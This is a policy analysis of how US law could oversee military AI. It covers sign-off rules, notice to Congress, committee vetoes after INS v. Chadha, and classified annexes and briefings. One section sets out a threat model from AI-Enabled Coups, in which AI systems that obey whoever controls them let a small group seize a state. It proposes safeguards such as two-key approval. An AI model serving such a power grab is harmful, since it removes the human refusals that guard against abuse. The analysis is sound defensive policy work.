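Because who signs depends on a number, the sponsor can't easily keep a dangerous launch away from the president by describing it as routine, and the president doesn't have to read about every small radioactive heater. Michael's "different risk levels" could work similarly, with one under secretary approving the lowest tier and several signatories approving the highest.

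However, AI has no equivalent of a radiation dose. An agency could choose tests that made its system look safe enough for a lower tier, so someone outside the programme would have to check the choice of tier as well as the system. Space launches with nuclear material are also rare enough to justify a long review, but there may soon be thousands of military AI systems.

### Shared approval as a check on abuse

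Another reason to require several signatures is that an official might be dishonest, not just mistaken. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. Leaders who tried this in the past needed soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom could refuse to help or warn others. If AI systems did that work and obeyed whoever controlled them, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate. They recommend rules and technical safeguards to stop anyone from using AI systems this way.

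On this view, no single official should be able to authorise a use of AI that replaces many people who might otherwise refuse an order. Requiring a second signature would ensure that at least one other person could refuse. The rule would apply, for example, to putting one commander in control of thousands of armed drones within the country, or to changing whose instructions a military model follows.

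Requiring signatures could hinder a coup, even though a plotter would probably ignore the paperwork on the day itself. The AI systems involved would have to be in place beforehand, and a plotter would most likely introduce them in ordinary times, with a respectable explanation. At that stage a missing signature would give engineers and officers a lawful reason to refuse. Developers could also build the rule into the software, so that it would not accept certain commands without two people's keys.

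A more serious difficulty is that the president can dismiss every official in the table at the start of this section. Requiring signatures from three people who depend on the president for their jobs may catch an error, but it offers little protection if the president is the danger. Deeks's AI Determination offers the least, because it gives the decision to the president, who has the most power to misuse. However, her proposal was mainly meant to prevent unsafe systems and uninformed decisions, and the president is a more natural choice for that purpose. To guard against a seizure of power, at least one signatory would have to be someone the president cannot remove, such as a judge.

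The strength of this argument depends on how soon AI could do the work of soldiers and officials without their cooperation, and people who study the question disagree. A drafter can require the extra signature without settling that disagreement, because it would add little work and apply only to the few uses that concentrate control in this way.

### The cost of more signatures

Adding signatories can make each one less careful, because each assumes that somebody else has read the file. In the earlier example, three independent reviewers would do worse than one careful reviewer only if each missed the flaw more than 58% of the time. That is a high miss rate, but an official who signs without reading the file misses every flaw. Shared approval can also weaken accountability after a failure, because each official can blame the others.

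One remedy is to make each official sign for something different. The tester could sign that the evidence supports the claimed error rate, and the military signatory could sign that troops can keep to the limits on use. One named official would still answer for the overall decision. The directive instead requires all three reviewers to verify the whole list, which makes it harder to say afterwards who should have caught a particular mistake.

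Any signatory who can refuse a bad system can also wrongly refuse a good one. If three reviewers each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good weapon, they would block about 27% of good weapons. Reviews also take time, particularly when each official waits for the previous one to finish.

On 28 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons. It requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Every approval step gets a responsible owner and a deadline. If an approving authority has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that the department issued a corrected copy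 in November.

The memo is right that delay can kill people, since troops without a counter-drone weapon are exposed to drones. But it requires officials to sign an explanation when they refuse, and ExecutiveGov mentions no such requirement when they approve. An official short of time will find it easier to approve. An AI statute could adopt the memo's deadlines, require signed reasons for either decision, and state that silence never counts as approval.

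The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves work, but more officials then depend on one set of results, so a mistake in the first review can affect every service that buys the weapon.

For most high-risk military systems, two signatures based on separate evidence would probably be better than three based on the same file. In the illustrative numbers above, two reviewers who each read two independent tests would let a flaw through about 5% of the time, less than half the rate for three reviewers who share a single test. One signatory should be a senior official responsible for the mission, and the other a tester whose budget and career do not depend on the programme. If they read the file at the same time and to the same deadline, the second signature need not add much delay.

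## Notifying the legislature

Even two independent signatories would normally both work for the executive branch, so most proposals also require someone to inform Congress. With two exceptions, the 2026 bills don't give Congress a way to stop a system once the notice arrives. The effect of a notice therefore depends mostly on its timing and on what the committees do next.

### What committees can do without a veto

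When a committee learns of a planned deployment, its staff can ask for details such as a targeting program's error rate in towns or the name of the officer who can switch it off. A weak answer gives the committee a reason to hold a hearing, and senators can delay the department's nominees until they get a better answer. None of this binds the department, but officials who expect the questions may fix a problem before they send the notice.

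Binding action takes longer because Congress can forbid spending on a system only by passing a law, usually the annual defence policy act or an appropriations act. The Senate committee finished its draft of the current defence bill in June, but the bill had not become law by early December. On that timetable, a system that entered service in March would run for about nine months before a funding limit took effect.

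How much scrutiny a notice gets also depends on who chairs the committee, because the chair decides whether to hold a hearing. From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees under a Republican president, so a notice sent that spring will probably get more scrutiny than it would have a year earlier. A statute has to work whether or not the chair belongs to the president's party, and it could give the senior minority member a right to a briefing on any notice.

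Congress's other powers can make up for late notice, as the Pentagon's planned command for autonomous warfare shows. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can establish the command under existing law and notify Congress up to 60 days later. But the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may need legislation.

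### One deployment under each timetable

The table below assumes that the department wants to start using a system on 1 March 2027. The rules cover different systems, so each row also assumes that the system falls under the rule in that row.

| Rule | Latest date for notice | Effect of an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand's bill, first deployment of a category | 14 February, or 3 March in extraordinary circumstances | None |
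| Gillibrand's bill, weapon allowed under an exception to its ban | 30 January | None |
| Slotkin's bill, waiver for an autonomous weapon | Five days after the waiver, whatever the deployment date | None |
| Coons and Reed's bill, weapon without continuous human monitoring | 30 January | The weapon does not get its exemption |
| Existing law, waiver under Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after the waiver | None |

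The 15 days' notice in Gillibrand's bill can include a recess. Notice given on Sunday 14 February 2027, for example, might leave members five working days in Washington before the deployment, because Congress usually takes a recess in the week of Presidents' Day, which falls on the 15th. Counting only days when Congress is in session would prevent this, although in August it could delay a system by weeks.

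In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could instead send the notice up to 48 hours after deployment, with a statement describing the circumstances. The secretary alone would judge whether they were extraordinary. Still, a deadline in hours is much better than the "timely fashion" standard in covert action law.

Under Slotkin's bill, the deadline for notifying Congress depends on when the secretary signs the waiver. If a weapon were due to be deployed on 1 March and the secretary signed its fielding waiver on 4 January, Congress would have to be notified by 9 January, seven weeks before deployment. If the secretary signed on 27 February, the notice could arrive on 4 March, after troops had been using the weapon for three days. Congress might have heard about the weapon much earlier, though, because the bill also requires notice of a waiver for formal development.

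The bill is unclear about whether the defence committees must receive the secretary's certification before a waiver takes effect. One paragraph allows a waiver only if the secretary certifies to the committees that the conditions hold, which suggests that they must. The next paragraph gives the secretary five days after the waiver to submit the certification. A drafter who wants prior notice should require certification before the waiver takes effect and delete the five-day period.

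Coons and Reed's bill starts its 30-day objection period on the day the secretary submits the notice, so if the secretary submitted it on 30 January, the committees would have until 28 February to object. The notice has to cover only the weapon's "intended use". Before the exemption applies, the secretary must review the weapon and find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The bill does not require the secretary to send the committees that review, although it would be the most useful document for deciding whether to object.

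Neither this clause nor Gillibrand's list of contents requires the notice to state the planned deployment date, so a committee might not know how long it had before deployment.

Notice is most useful before deployment, when the department can still change the plan easily. Once units have trained with a system, a committee that wants it withdrawn has to argue for taking equipment away from troops. Later notice is easier to defend in a real emergency, or for a small change to a system the committees already know about.

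### Later systems in the same category

Gillibrand's bill requires the 15-day notice only before the "initial operational deployment of a category" of AI application. One of its categories covers all AI that supports lethal targeting decisions. If the department gave notice in February 2027 of a program that recommends vehicles as targets, it could later deploy any of these without another notice:

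- a rival developer's program with a higher error rate;
- a program that recommends individual people on the basis of their phone records;
- the original program in a different war.

The first two would still need written approval from a senior official. The committees might hear about them at an annual briefing, but the bill requires only that the briefing cover how the department is carrying out the section.

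Weapons are less likely to go unreported, because the secretary would have to send a certification 30 days before fielding each weapon that relied on an exception to the bill's ban, even if the department had fielded similar weapons before. The gap in notification therefore mainly affects software, such as targeting programs and offensive cyber tools.

For some categories, the department might never have to send a first notice. Before her 2025 book came out, Deeks wrote that the Pentagon was already using computer vision to find potential targets in drone footage. A lawyer could argue that the initial deployment in the targeting category happened before the bill became law, and that the department doesn't have to give notice of any later one.

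Replacing "a category of" with "each" would close both gaps for new systems. The bill would also need to require notice when the use of an existing system changes significantly. To limit the number of notices, it could let the department report the least dangerous systems together every three months.

### The objection clause and *INS v. Chadha*

Only the objection clause in Coons and Reed's bill lets a committee block an action by objecting. The notice goes to the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber, and an objection from any one of the four is enough. The department could still use the weapon, but it would have to drop its plan to use it unmonitored, because the bill's ordinary rules would still apply and require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons.

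The Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student, had overstayed his US visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because deportation would cause him extreme hardship, using a power that Congress had given to the attorney general. The same statute let either chamber cancel a suspension by resolution. In December 1975 the House cancelled Chadha's suspension and five others without a recorded vote.

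The Court held that the House's resolution was a legislative act, because it changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, including Chadha and the attorney general. Under the Constitution, both chambers must pass such an act and send it to the president to sign or veto. The House had acted alone, so its resolution had no effect. Justice Byron White dissented. He warned that the decision would invalidate similar clauses in nearly 200 statutes, and said Congress relied on these clauses to control the powers it delegated.

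A committee's objection has the same defect, since a committee is only part of one chamber. The defect remains even if the objection merely leaves the ordinary rules in place, because that was also true in Chadha's case. The ordinary rule was deportation, the attorney general had made an exception, and the House removed it.

A court would probably also reject the defence that an objection takes nothing away because the weapon's exemption does not begin until the 30 days have passed. In 1982 a federal appeals court struck down a clause that also stopped something before it had begun. The clause barred the housing department from spending money on a reorganisation without the prior approval of the appropriations committees.

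Despite these rulings, Congress has kept writing committee vetoes into law. Louis Fisher, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, counted more than 400 in about two decades after *Chadha*. Presidents often sign the bills and announce that they will treat the clauses as requirements only to notify the committees. Agencies often seek the committees' approval anyway, because those committees decide their budgets the following year.

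In 1984, the Reagan administration objected to a rule requiring NASA to get committee approval before exceeding certain spending caps. The House Appropriations Committee responded by proposing to repeal both the rule and NASA's power to exceed the caps, so the agency would have needed a new law each time it wanted to spend more. NASA's administrator, James Beggs, then offered to keep seeking the committees' approval under an informal agreement.

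Such bargains can fail when an administration values something more than the committees' goodwill. By custom, the Pentagon asks the defence committees to agree before it moves large sums between accounts. In 2019 it moved $1 billion towards barriers on the Mexican border even though the House Armed Services Committee had refused the request.

The AI clause could survive for years in the same way, since a secretary might respect objections without conceding that they were binding. If a secretary ignored an objection, it would be hard to find anyone with standing to sue.

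If the objection clause did reach a court, perhaps because a contractor had lost a sale, the result could be worse than having no clause. In *Chadha* the Court struck down the legislative veto but left the attorney general's power intact. If a court did the same here, the secretary could exempt an unmonitored weapon just by sending a notice. A drafter who wants an objection clause should therefore add a sentence ending the exemption if a court strikes the clause down.

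### Alternatives to a committee veto

A joint resolution avoids the constitutional problem because both chambers pass it and it goes to the president. One form is a resolution of disapproval, under which the system goes ahead unless Congress acts, and a president who supports the system can veto the resolution. Congress can block foreign arms sales this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him.

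When a resolution of approval is required, the system is blocked unless Congress passes one. Gillibrand's bill would require one for any autonomous weapon outside its exceptions, such as a drone that hunts radar trucks by itself. A member would have 30 days after the secretary's request to introduce the resolution. If a committee had not reported the resolution within 20 days of its introduction, the committee would be discharged from considering it. In the Senate, opponents could not filibuster the motion to begin debate, and debate could last no more than 10 hours.

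This would be quick by congressional standards, but not certain. If the secretary sent a request on 1 February 2027 and members introduced the resolution the same day, the committees could hold it until 21 February. That would leave eight days for both chambers to vote and the president to sign before a 1 March fielding. The bill has no matching fast track for the House floor, so the leadership there could delay a vote.

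The procedure also contains a drafting error. The bill allows fielding only after a resolution "specifically naming the system and the authorized mission set". But the fast track applies only to a resolution with fixed wording, which identifies the weapon by the date of the secretary's request and has no space for a name or a mission. No resolution can therefore both satisfy the naming rule and qualify for the fast track. Adding blanks for the system and the mission set to the fixed wording would solve this.

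Congress can also attach conditions to funding. An appropriations act could forbid spending on fielding a weapon until 30 days after the secretary sends the committees the weapon's test results. This would be lawful because the condition depends on the secretary's actions, not on a committee's approval. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 used a related method, withholding a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the department gave Congress video of its strikes on suspected drug boats.

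For most high-risk systems, a 30-day waiting period enforced by a bar on spending is probably the best choice. It would survive a court challenge and give the committees time to object publicly. Approval resolutions take up scarce floor time, so they make more sense for the few weapons that Congress would otherwise ban.

### What the Pentagon must already report

Three requirements to notify Congress about autonomous weapons are already law, as the Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026. All three notifications go to the four defence committees.

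| Subject | Deadline | What the committees should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days of the change | A description of the change and the reasons for it |
| Waivers under the directive | Within 30 days of the waiver | The rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 31 December each year from 2025 to 2029 | Lists of weapons approved, waived from review, under review and not approved |

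The annual lists could show whether the directive's senior reviewers have ever approved or rejected a weapon. Officials were still "tight-lipped" about this in December 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That month, the U.S. Congress passed *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, which requires the lists.

No public record appears to show whether the Pentagon submitted the first report, due on 31 December 2025, or what the lists contained. The committees may have received it without the public knowing, because the law requires an unclassified report but does not require anyone to publish it. The second report is due at the end of December 2026. A committee that wanted to show the law was working could publish the unclassified part, or at least confirm that the report had arrived.

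It is also unclear whether the committees have received notice of a change to the directive. If the department met the White House deadline of 3 September for a new version, the committees should have received notice by 3 October, but none had become public by early December. The U.S. Congress's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, added the newer duty to report waivers and extended the annual lists to cover legal reviews, including any that officials waived.

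Even complete annual lists wouldn't have to state where or when the military has used a weapon, although the law's title mentions deployment. They would also leave out weapons that staff have judged exempt from review. The directive already requires staff to document those judgements, so Congress could ask for a fifth list without creating much extra work.

The department's classification of a weapon also affects what Congress can learn from lists of autonomous weapons. Tan points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The Altius drone, made by the defence company Anduril, may be an example. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Such a drone need not be listed as autonomous,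 so Congress could not use the lists to count the weapons that would become autonomous if procedures changed.

Senator Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require broader reports. The first would be due within a year of enactment, then one every six months until the sixth year. They would summarise autonomous weapons in development as well as those in the field. Coons and Reed's bill would require a yearly report until 2037, but specifies only that it cover "the administration of this section".

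The duty to report policy changes has another gap, which is that it covers only one directive. In April 2026 the military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, the new text envisions systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doctrine may affect the use of AI as much as a change to the directive would, but the notification law does not appear to cover it. A better law would apply to any department policy that changes how much human judgement the use of force requires.

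### Whether committees can use the notices

Deeks lists thin staffing and limited expertise among the reasons Congress struggles to oversee national security. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about 78 person-days. With only nine working days between the 14 February notice and the 1 March deployment, a committee would need about nine people working full-time to do an equally thorough review.

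A realistic aim is for staff to decide within an hour whether a notice deserves a week of work. The notice's first page should state what the system does, whether it can attack without an operator's decision, how often it was wrong in tests, and what has changed since any earlier notice. Staff could then focus on the few systems with the worst test results or the widest use, and ask the Government Accountability Office to check a sample of the rest.

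The joint committee on AI that Deeks proposes would have a permanent staff and could work as an in-house think tank. Congress once had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995 after Congress cut its funding. A permanent staff could compare a new notice with earlier ones and spot when an agency had copied its answers. But the armed services and appropriations committees would still control the legislation and the money, so the joint committee's advice would have an effect only if they wanted it.

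Committees can make better use of their existing staff when notices are unclassified, because aides without security clearances can read them. Committees can also ask university engineers or retired officers whether the test results support the claims. Slotkin's bill requires an unclassified notice, with a classified annex if the secretary thinks one is necessary. Gillibrand's bill has no rule on the form of its 15-day notice, so the department could classify all of it and keep most of those people from reading it.

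## Protecting classified information without defeating oversight

If the Pentagon classifies a notice, few people can scrutinise it, but publishing it could help an enemy. A drafter has to decide who may see the details of a secret AI system and what to tell everyone else. This is harder for AI than for earlier secret programmes, because even people with full access to a system may be unable to tell why it behaves as it does.

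### The double black box

The title of Deeks's book refers to a "double black box". The outer box is official secrecy, which hides a programme from the public, the courts and most of Congress. The inner box is the AI model, whose reasoning is hard to follow even for its builders.

A security clearance can give someone access to a secret AI system without showing them why it produced a particular result. Suppose a navy has a secret program that estimates how likely each nearby vessel is to carry missiles, and it rates a fishing boat at 93%. A journalist can't ask about the rating because she doesn't know the program exists. An officer with the right clearance can see the rating but not what produced it. An engineer can inspect the billions of numbers inside the model, but usually can't tell from them why it gave that rating.

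In a review of Deeks's book, Patel writes that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Patel adds that legislators may not find out why an AI weapon failed, or whether an important intelligence report came from an AI tool, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the Senate intelligence committee sent to the full chamber in May, would require intelligence agencies to label any intelligence they produce with AI for lethal targeting. The label would name the system, the task it did and someone who can answer questions, and it would have to stay visible to everyone who later used the material. An investigator could then trace a bad strike to a particular AI system, but the label would not explain why the system made the mistake.

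Testing can partly make up for not knowing how an AI program reaches its conclusions. A reviewer who can't find out why a program gave a fishing boat a score of 93% can still run it on 1,000 boats whose cargo the navy already knows and count the errors. Overseers therefore need test data and the right to run their own tests, as well as documents. Most existing arrangements for sharing secrets with Congress provide only documents or briefings.

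### Why agencies limit access

Agencies have two main reasons for sharing classified information with few people, and the first is that somebody may leak it. On 19 June 2002 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a closed congressional inquiry about two messages that the agency had intercepted on the eve of the September 11 attacks. CNN reported their wording the same day. The report could have warned al-Qaeda that the NSA was listening to a particular channel. The FBI investigated the leak, but prosecutors charged nobody.

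The other reason is that even an accurate public description can expose a weakness. If the army disclosed that its radar-hunting drone cannot recognise trucks under wet netting, the enemy would hide its trucks that way. This risk complicates oversight, because a list of known failures is one of the most useful things a committee can receive.

Presidents also claim a constitutional power to withhold classified information from Congress. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said the president's power to control national security information comes primarily from the Constitution. But that case concerned a navy employee's security clearance, and the Court did not decide what a president may keep from Congress.

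The strength of the argument from leaks depends on how many people already know the secret. If each of them independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of n people leaks it that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| People outside Congress who know | Congress is told nothing | 8 leaders are told | 40 members and aides are told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
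| 500 | 39.4% | 39.8% | 41.7% |

These figures are illustrative, and a politician who dislikes a programme may be more likely to leak than an engineer who works on it. Still, telling 40 people in Congress nearly triples the risk of a leak about a raid that only 20 people are planning, but barely changes the risk for an AI system that hundreds of soldiers, officials and contractors use. Some of the largest leaks of recent years came from people with no connection to Congress, including Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, in 2013 and a member of the Air National Guard in 2023.

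### A public notice with a secret annex

Slotkin's bill provides for an unclassified notice with an optional classified annex. In principle, this would let the public learn that an autonomous weapon exists while the committees read the sensitive details in a secure room.

The secretary decides what goes in the annex, and the bill sets no minimum for the public part. A secretary could publish one sentence announcing a waiver for "an autonomous system" and classify the rest. The bill's rule on form also cites the wrong paragraph. It applies to notices "under paragraph (1)", which covers the certification, but the duty to notify Congress is in paragraph (2). A court would probably read the rule as intended, but correcting the number would remove the doubt.

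A better clause would list what the secretary must publish. For the drone, this could include:

- the fact that a waiver exists, and the date it expires;
- whether the weapon may attack people or only objects;
- who ran the tests, and whether the weapon met the error limit set beforehand;
- the name of the official who signed.

None of this would show an enemy how to hide a truck from the drone. The places where the army plans to use the drone and the conditions that cause it to make errors could stay in the annex.

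Gillibrand's bill uses an annex in almost the opposite way. If the secretary asks Congress to approve an otherwise banned autonomous weapon, the request must include a classified annex containing the whole argument, including the limits on the weapon's use, the technical safeguards, the role of human judgement, a legal opinion, and an explanation of why less autonomous weapons could not do the job. Few justifications in the 2026 bills have to explain why alternatives won't work, so it is a pity that this one must be secret. Members of both chambers would vote on the weapon, but most would have to read the reasons in a secure room without their own aides. If only the parts that need secrecy had to go in the annex, outside lawyers and engineers could examine the rest.

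The Senate's intelligence bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to review how agencies use AI to support lethal targeting and to report within 180 days. The report would be unclassified but could include a classified annex. It would have to identify the tools, their level of autonomy, and whether a person must check their output before anyone else receives it.

A separate section requires a report every six months on any "novel use" of AI that an agency is considering for the coming year, including new capabilities and high-impact uses. Committees would learn of these plans before the agency had decided on them, earlier than under any of the military bills. The reports would also have to cover which tests remain and whether the agency can pay for them. But the whole report must be classified. Even a published count, such as "14 novel uses, three of them in targeting", would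 let outsiders see whether the number was growing.

### Telling only eight leaders

In extraordinary circumstances, a president may limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president may also include other congressional leaders.

This limited notification works reasonably well for a single, short operation. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA told a few members of Congress about the house it was watching, and the information stayed secret. Limited notification works much less well for a programme that lasts for years, as the surveillance that began after the September 11 attacks showed.

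President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without court orders. From 25 October 2001, officials secretly briefed senior members of the intelligence committees, and sometimes other leaders, on the programme. In a 2009 report, the inspectors general of five agencies counted 17 briefings by NSA directors before The New York Times revealed the interception in December 2005.

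Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on 17 July 2003. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that day because he was not allowed to involve his staff. Rockefeller said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult anyone who was. "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities," he wrote. He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices.

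Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA for most of this period, told the inspectors general that nobody in the briefings had ever suggested stopping the programme. Rockefeller's letter suggests that this silence was poor evidence of consent, because a member who objected had no expert to help refine the objection, could not raise it with colleagues on the committee, and would have broken the law by making it public.

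Tight secrecy also weakened review within the executive. At first, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who worked on the programme's legality. When other lawyers gained access in 2003, they found serious flaws in his analysis. In March 2004 senior officials prepared to resign over the programme, and Bush changed parts of it. The inspectors general concluded that relying on a single lawyer had been inappropriate and had contributed to factual errors. This case closely fits Deeks's general point that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink.

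In January 2006, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service concluded that restricting the briefings to a few leaders also appeared inconsistent with the law. The law allowed limited notification for covert actions, but the surveillance looked more like ordinary intelligence collection, about which agencies must keep the full committees informed.

In 2010 Congress required a president who limits notification to give written reasons and to tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists, with a general description of it. After 180 days the president must either show them the finding or write a new statement explaining why not. The president must also keep a record of who was told and when. These rules are an improvement, but the president can renew the restriction every 180 days without limit, and the eight notified members have no legal right to bring an expert.

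An AI targeting system is more like the surveillance programme than the raid, because it may run for years and be hard to judge without technical help. If an AI statute allows limited notification, it should end when the system enters service or after 60 days, whichever comes first. Each leader should also be able to bring one cleared aide who understands the test results.

### Special access programmes

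Some military programmes are so secret that a person with a top secret clearance still needs separate permission to learn about them. Congress set the reporting rules for these special access programmes in section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. The rules include:

- a yearly report by 1 March on the budget, with a brief description, the main milestones and the costs of each programme;
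- a yearly report by 1 February justifying each new programme and identifying existing ones with similar technology or missions;
- 14 days' notice, in most cases, before the Pentagon changes a programme's classification or makes classified details public;
- a ban on starting a programme until the defence committees have received notice and 30 days have passed.

The two yearly reporting duties ended on 31 December 2021, according to a note in the code. A drafter who plans to rely on them should check whether another law has revived them. The code has no such note for the 30-day wait, which is a useful precedent because it makes the department delay a very secret programme for longer than Gillibrand's 15 days.

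The secretary may leave information out of a report if including it would harm national security. The secretary then gives that information, and the reason for the waiver, only to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. The defence subcommittees of the appropriations committees count separately under the law, so at most 12 people receive it. A federal commission on secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported in 1997 that officials told Congress of these "waived" programmes only orally.

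The waiver power covers the contents of reports and does not mention the 30-day wait. On a plain reading, the secretary must notify the committees before starting even the most secret programme. But the law does not specify what that notice must contain, so it could be very short.

The Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, a special access programme, shows how little oversight of secret work can reveal. In April 1990 Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, told Congress that the programme was on course. About five weeks later the contractors admitted that they could meet neither the schedule nor the price, and Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991. Secrecy was only part of the cause. Navy managers had also played down bad news, and secrecy meant that few outsiders could contradict them.

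Two features of section 119 would weaken oversight of AI. The reports it requires focus on cost and milestones, but a targeting program can cost little, meet its schedule and still make serious errors. The 30-day wait also applies only when a programme begins. If the department added a target-selection AI system to a special access programme that started in 2015, that rule would not require it to wait or send a new notice. A drafter could close this gap by treating the addition of a high-risk AI system as the start of a new programme.

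The U.S. Code has a parallel waiver for programmes under "alternative compensatory control measures", a lighter set of extra access limits. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*, the same part of the code bars the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting off the defence committees' access to classified programmes that the committees could already see when the 2022 defence act became law. The protection also covers programmes that come under the committees' jurisdiction later. It is worth copying because, without such a rule, an agency could respond to awkward questions about an AI system by moving it into a more restricted category.

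### Closed briefings

In a closed briefing, officials explain a programme in a secure room, answer questions and often take their papers away. Members can press for details that a written report would have left out, and officials may speak more frankly when they leave no document behind.

The lack of a document is also the main weakness. On 10 March 2004, after the Justice Department had objected to the surveillance programme, the White House called in congressional leaders to discuss it. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders had agreed that the programme should continue. Several of those present denied this. Gonzales wrote his notes only after the meeting, and the leaders had not approved them.

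A statute could require officials to leave a short written summary in the committee's safe, and give members a week to correct it. For AI, it could also require a demonstration. The committee's aides would learn more from choosing 50 past cases and watching the program handle them than from an hour of slides. Fifty cases are too few to measure a low error rate, but they could reveal obvious failures and would show whether the operators understood the system.

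### Delayed publication

Some secrets become less sensitive over time, so a law can require agencies to publish them later. The court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance works in secret, but since 2015 the government has had to review the court's most significant opinions for release. Patel credits these releases, despite their redactions, with showing the public how some surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules.

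An opinion that the government released in August 2013 shows both the value and the drawback of delayed disclosure. In October 2011, the court had found that one NSA method was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year, and that the agency's handling of them violated the Constitution. The public learned of this 22 months later, after Snowden's leaks and a lawsuit, too late to influence the original decision.

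Patel suggests applying the same approach to AI. An October 2024 presidential memorandum required national security agencies to list each year their AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety, but did not provide for publishing the lists. Agencies could publish unclassified summaries, or Congress could make them review the lists for release.

Models go out of date quickly, which makes delayed publication more practical for AI than for many weapons. Details of a model the army retired two years ago may help an enemy very little, unless its replacement shares the same flaws. Without a deadline, an agency that reviews its own secrets has little reason to finish the review, so a statute could require release three years after approval unless an official signs a statement giving a specific reason to wait.

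### The secrecy clauses in Gillibrand's bill

Gillibrand's bill has two clauses about secrecy. Both are in the section that makes AI contractors report security incidents and worrying model behaviour.

Under the first, the secretary must set up procedures for handling these reports to protect classified information, companies' trade secrets, and details of vulnerabilities that could harm national security if made public. Under the second, a rule for interpreting the section, nothing in it requires disclosure "in a manner inconsistent with the protection of classified information".

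The words "in a manner" most naturally control how the department sends a secret, for example by courier to a secure room instead of by ordinary email. They don't permit the department to keep the secret from the committees. An agency that wanted to withhold something might argue that they do, especially if an incident involved a special access programme that most committee members had no permission to see. Adding a sentence stating that the rule does not excuse the department from notifying the committees would prevent this argument.

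Neither clause applies to the rest of the bill. The 15-day notice and the 30-day certification for autonomous weapons have no handling procedures or matching rule of interpretation, and the certification has no rule on its form.

The bill's lack of a secrecy clause helps the committees in one way, because the department can't cite one to justify a notice with little detail. But since the 15-day notice must identify the responsible decision-makers and operators, the department would have an easy reason to classify at least part of it.

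Gillibrand's bill also doesn't address systems that belong to special access programmes. It requires notice to the armed services committees, while section 119 lets the secretary send the sensitive details of a special access report only to committee leaders. The department might claim that section 119 also lets it send the sensitive details of the new notice only to those leaders. The text doesn't support this, because the section's waiver applies only to its own reports, but the bill could settle the matter by requiring full notice "notwithstanding" any special access rules.

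The clause in Coons and Reed's bill that lets a committee object to an unmonitored weapon doesn't specify whether the notice should be classified. If it were classified, a committee would have 30 days to decide whether to object, without consulting anyone who lacks a security clearance.

### Who can check a secret authorisation

Even a well-designed notice needs a reader with the access and skill to find its mistakes, and no existing group has enough of both.

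| Reviewer | Access | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared committee staff | What the agency shows the committee | Usually law or policy, with few engineers |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all records of their own agency | Auditors and investigators, who can hire specialists |
| Government Accountability Office | Broad in defence, much narrower in intelligence | Engineers and data scientists |
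| A new AI oversight board | Whatever its statute grants | Whatever its budget allows |
| Allies | Systems that they share or operate alongside | High in a few countries |
| Whistleblowers | The project they work on | Often the highest of all |

Committee staff can learn a great deal if an agency gives them documents instead of briefings. From 2009, a small team from the Senate intelligence committee examined more than six million pages about the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects. The committee found, in a summary published in December 2014, that the agency had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed many of the findings. The CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the staff's computer files. The work took over five years. For an AI system that may be replaced within months,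 staff would need a faster method, such as running tests on the system itself.

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine and report to both the agency head and Congress. They don't need to wait for a notice. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence if that is necessary to protect national security, but the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general. President Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

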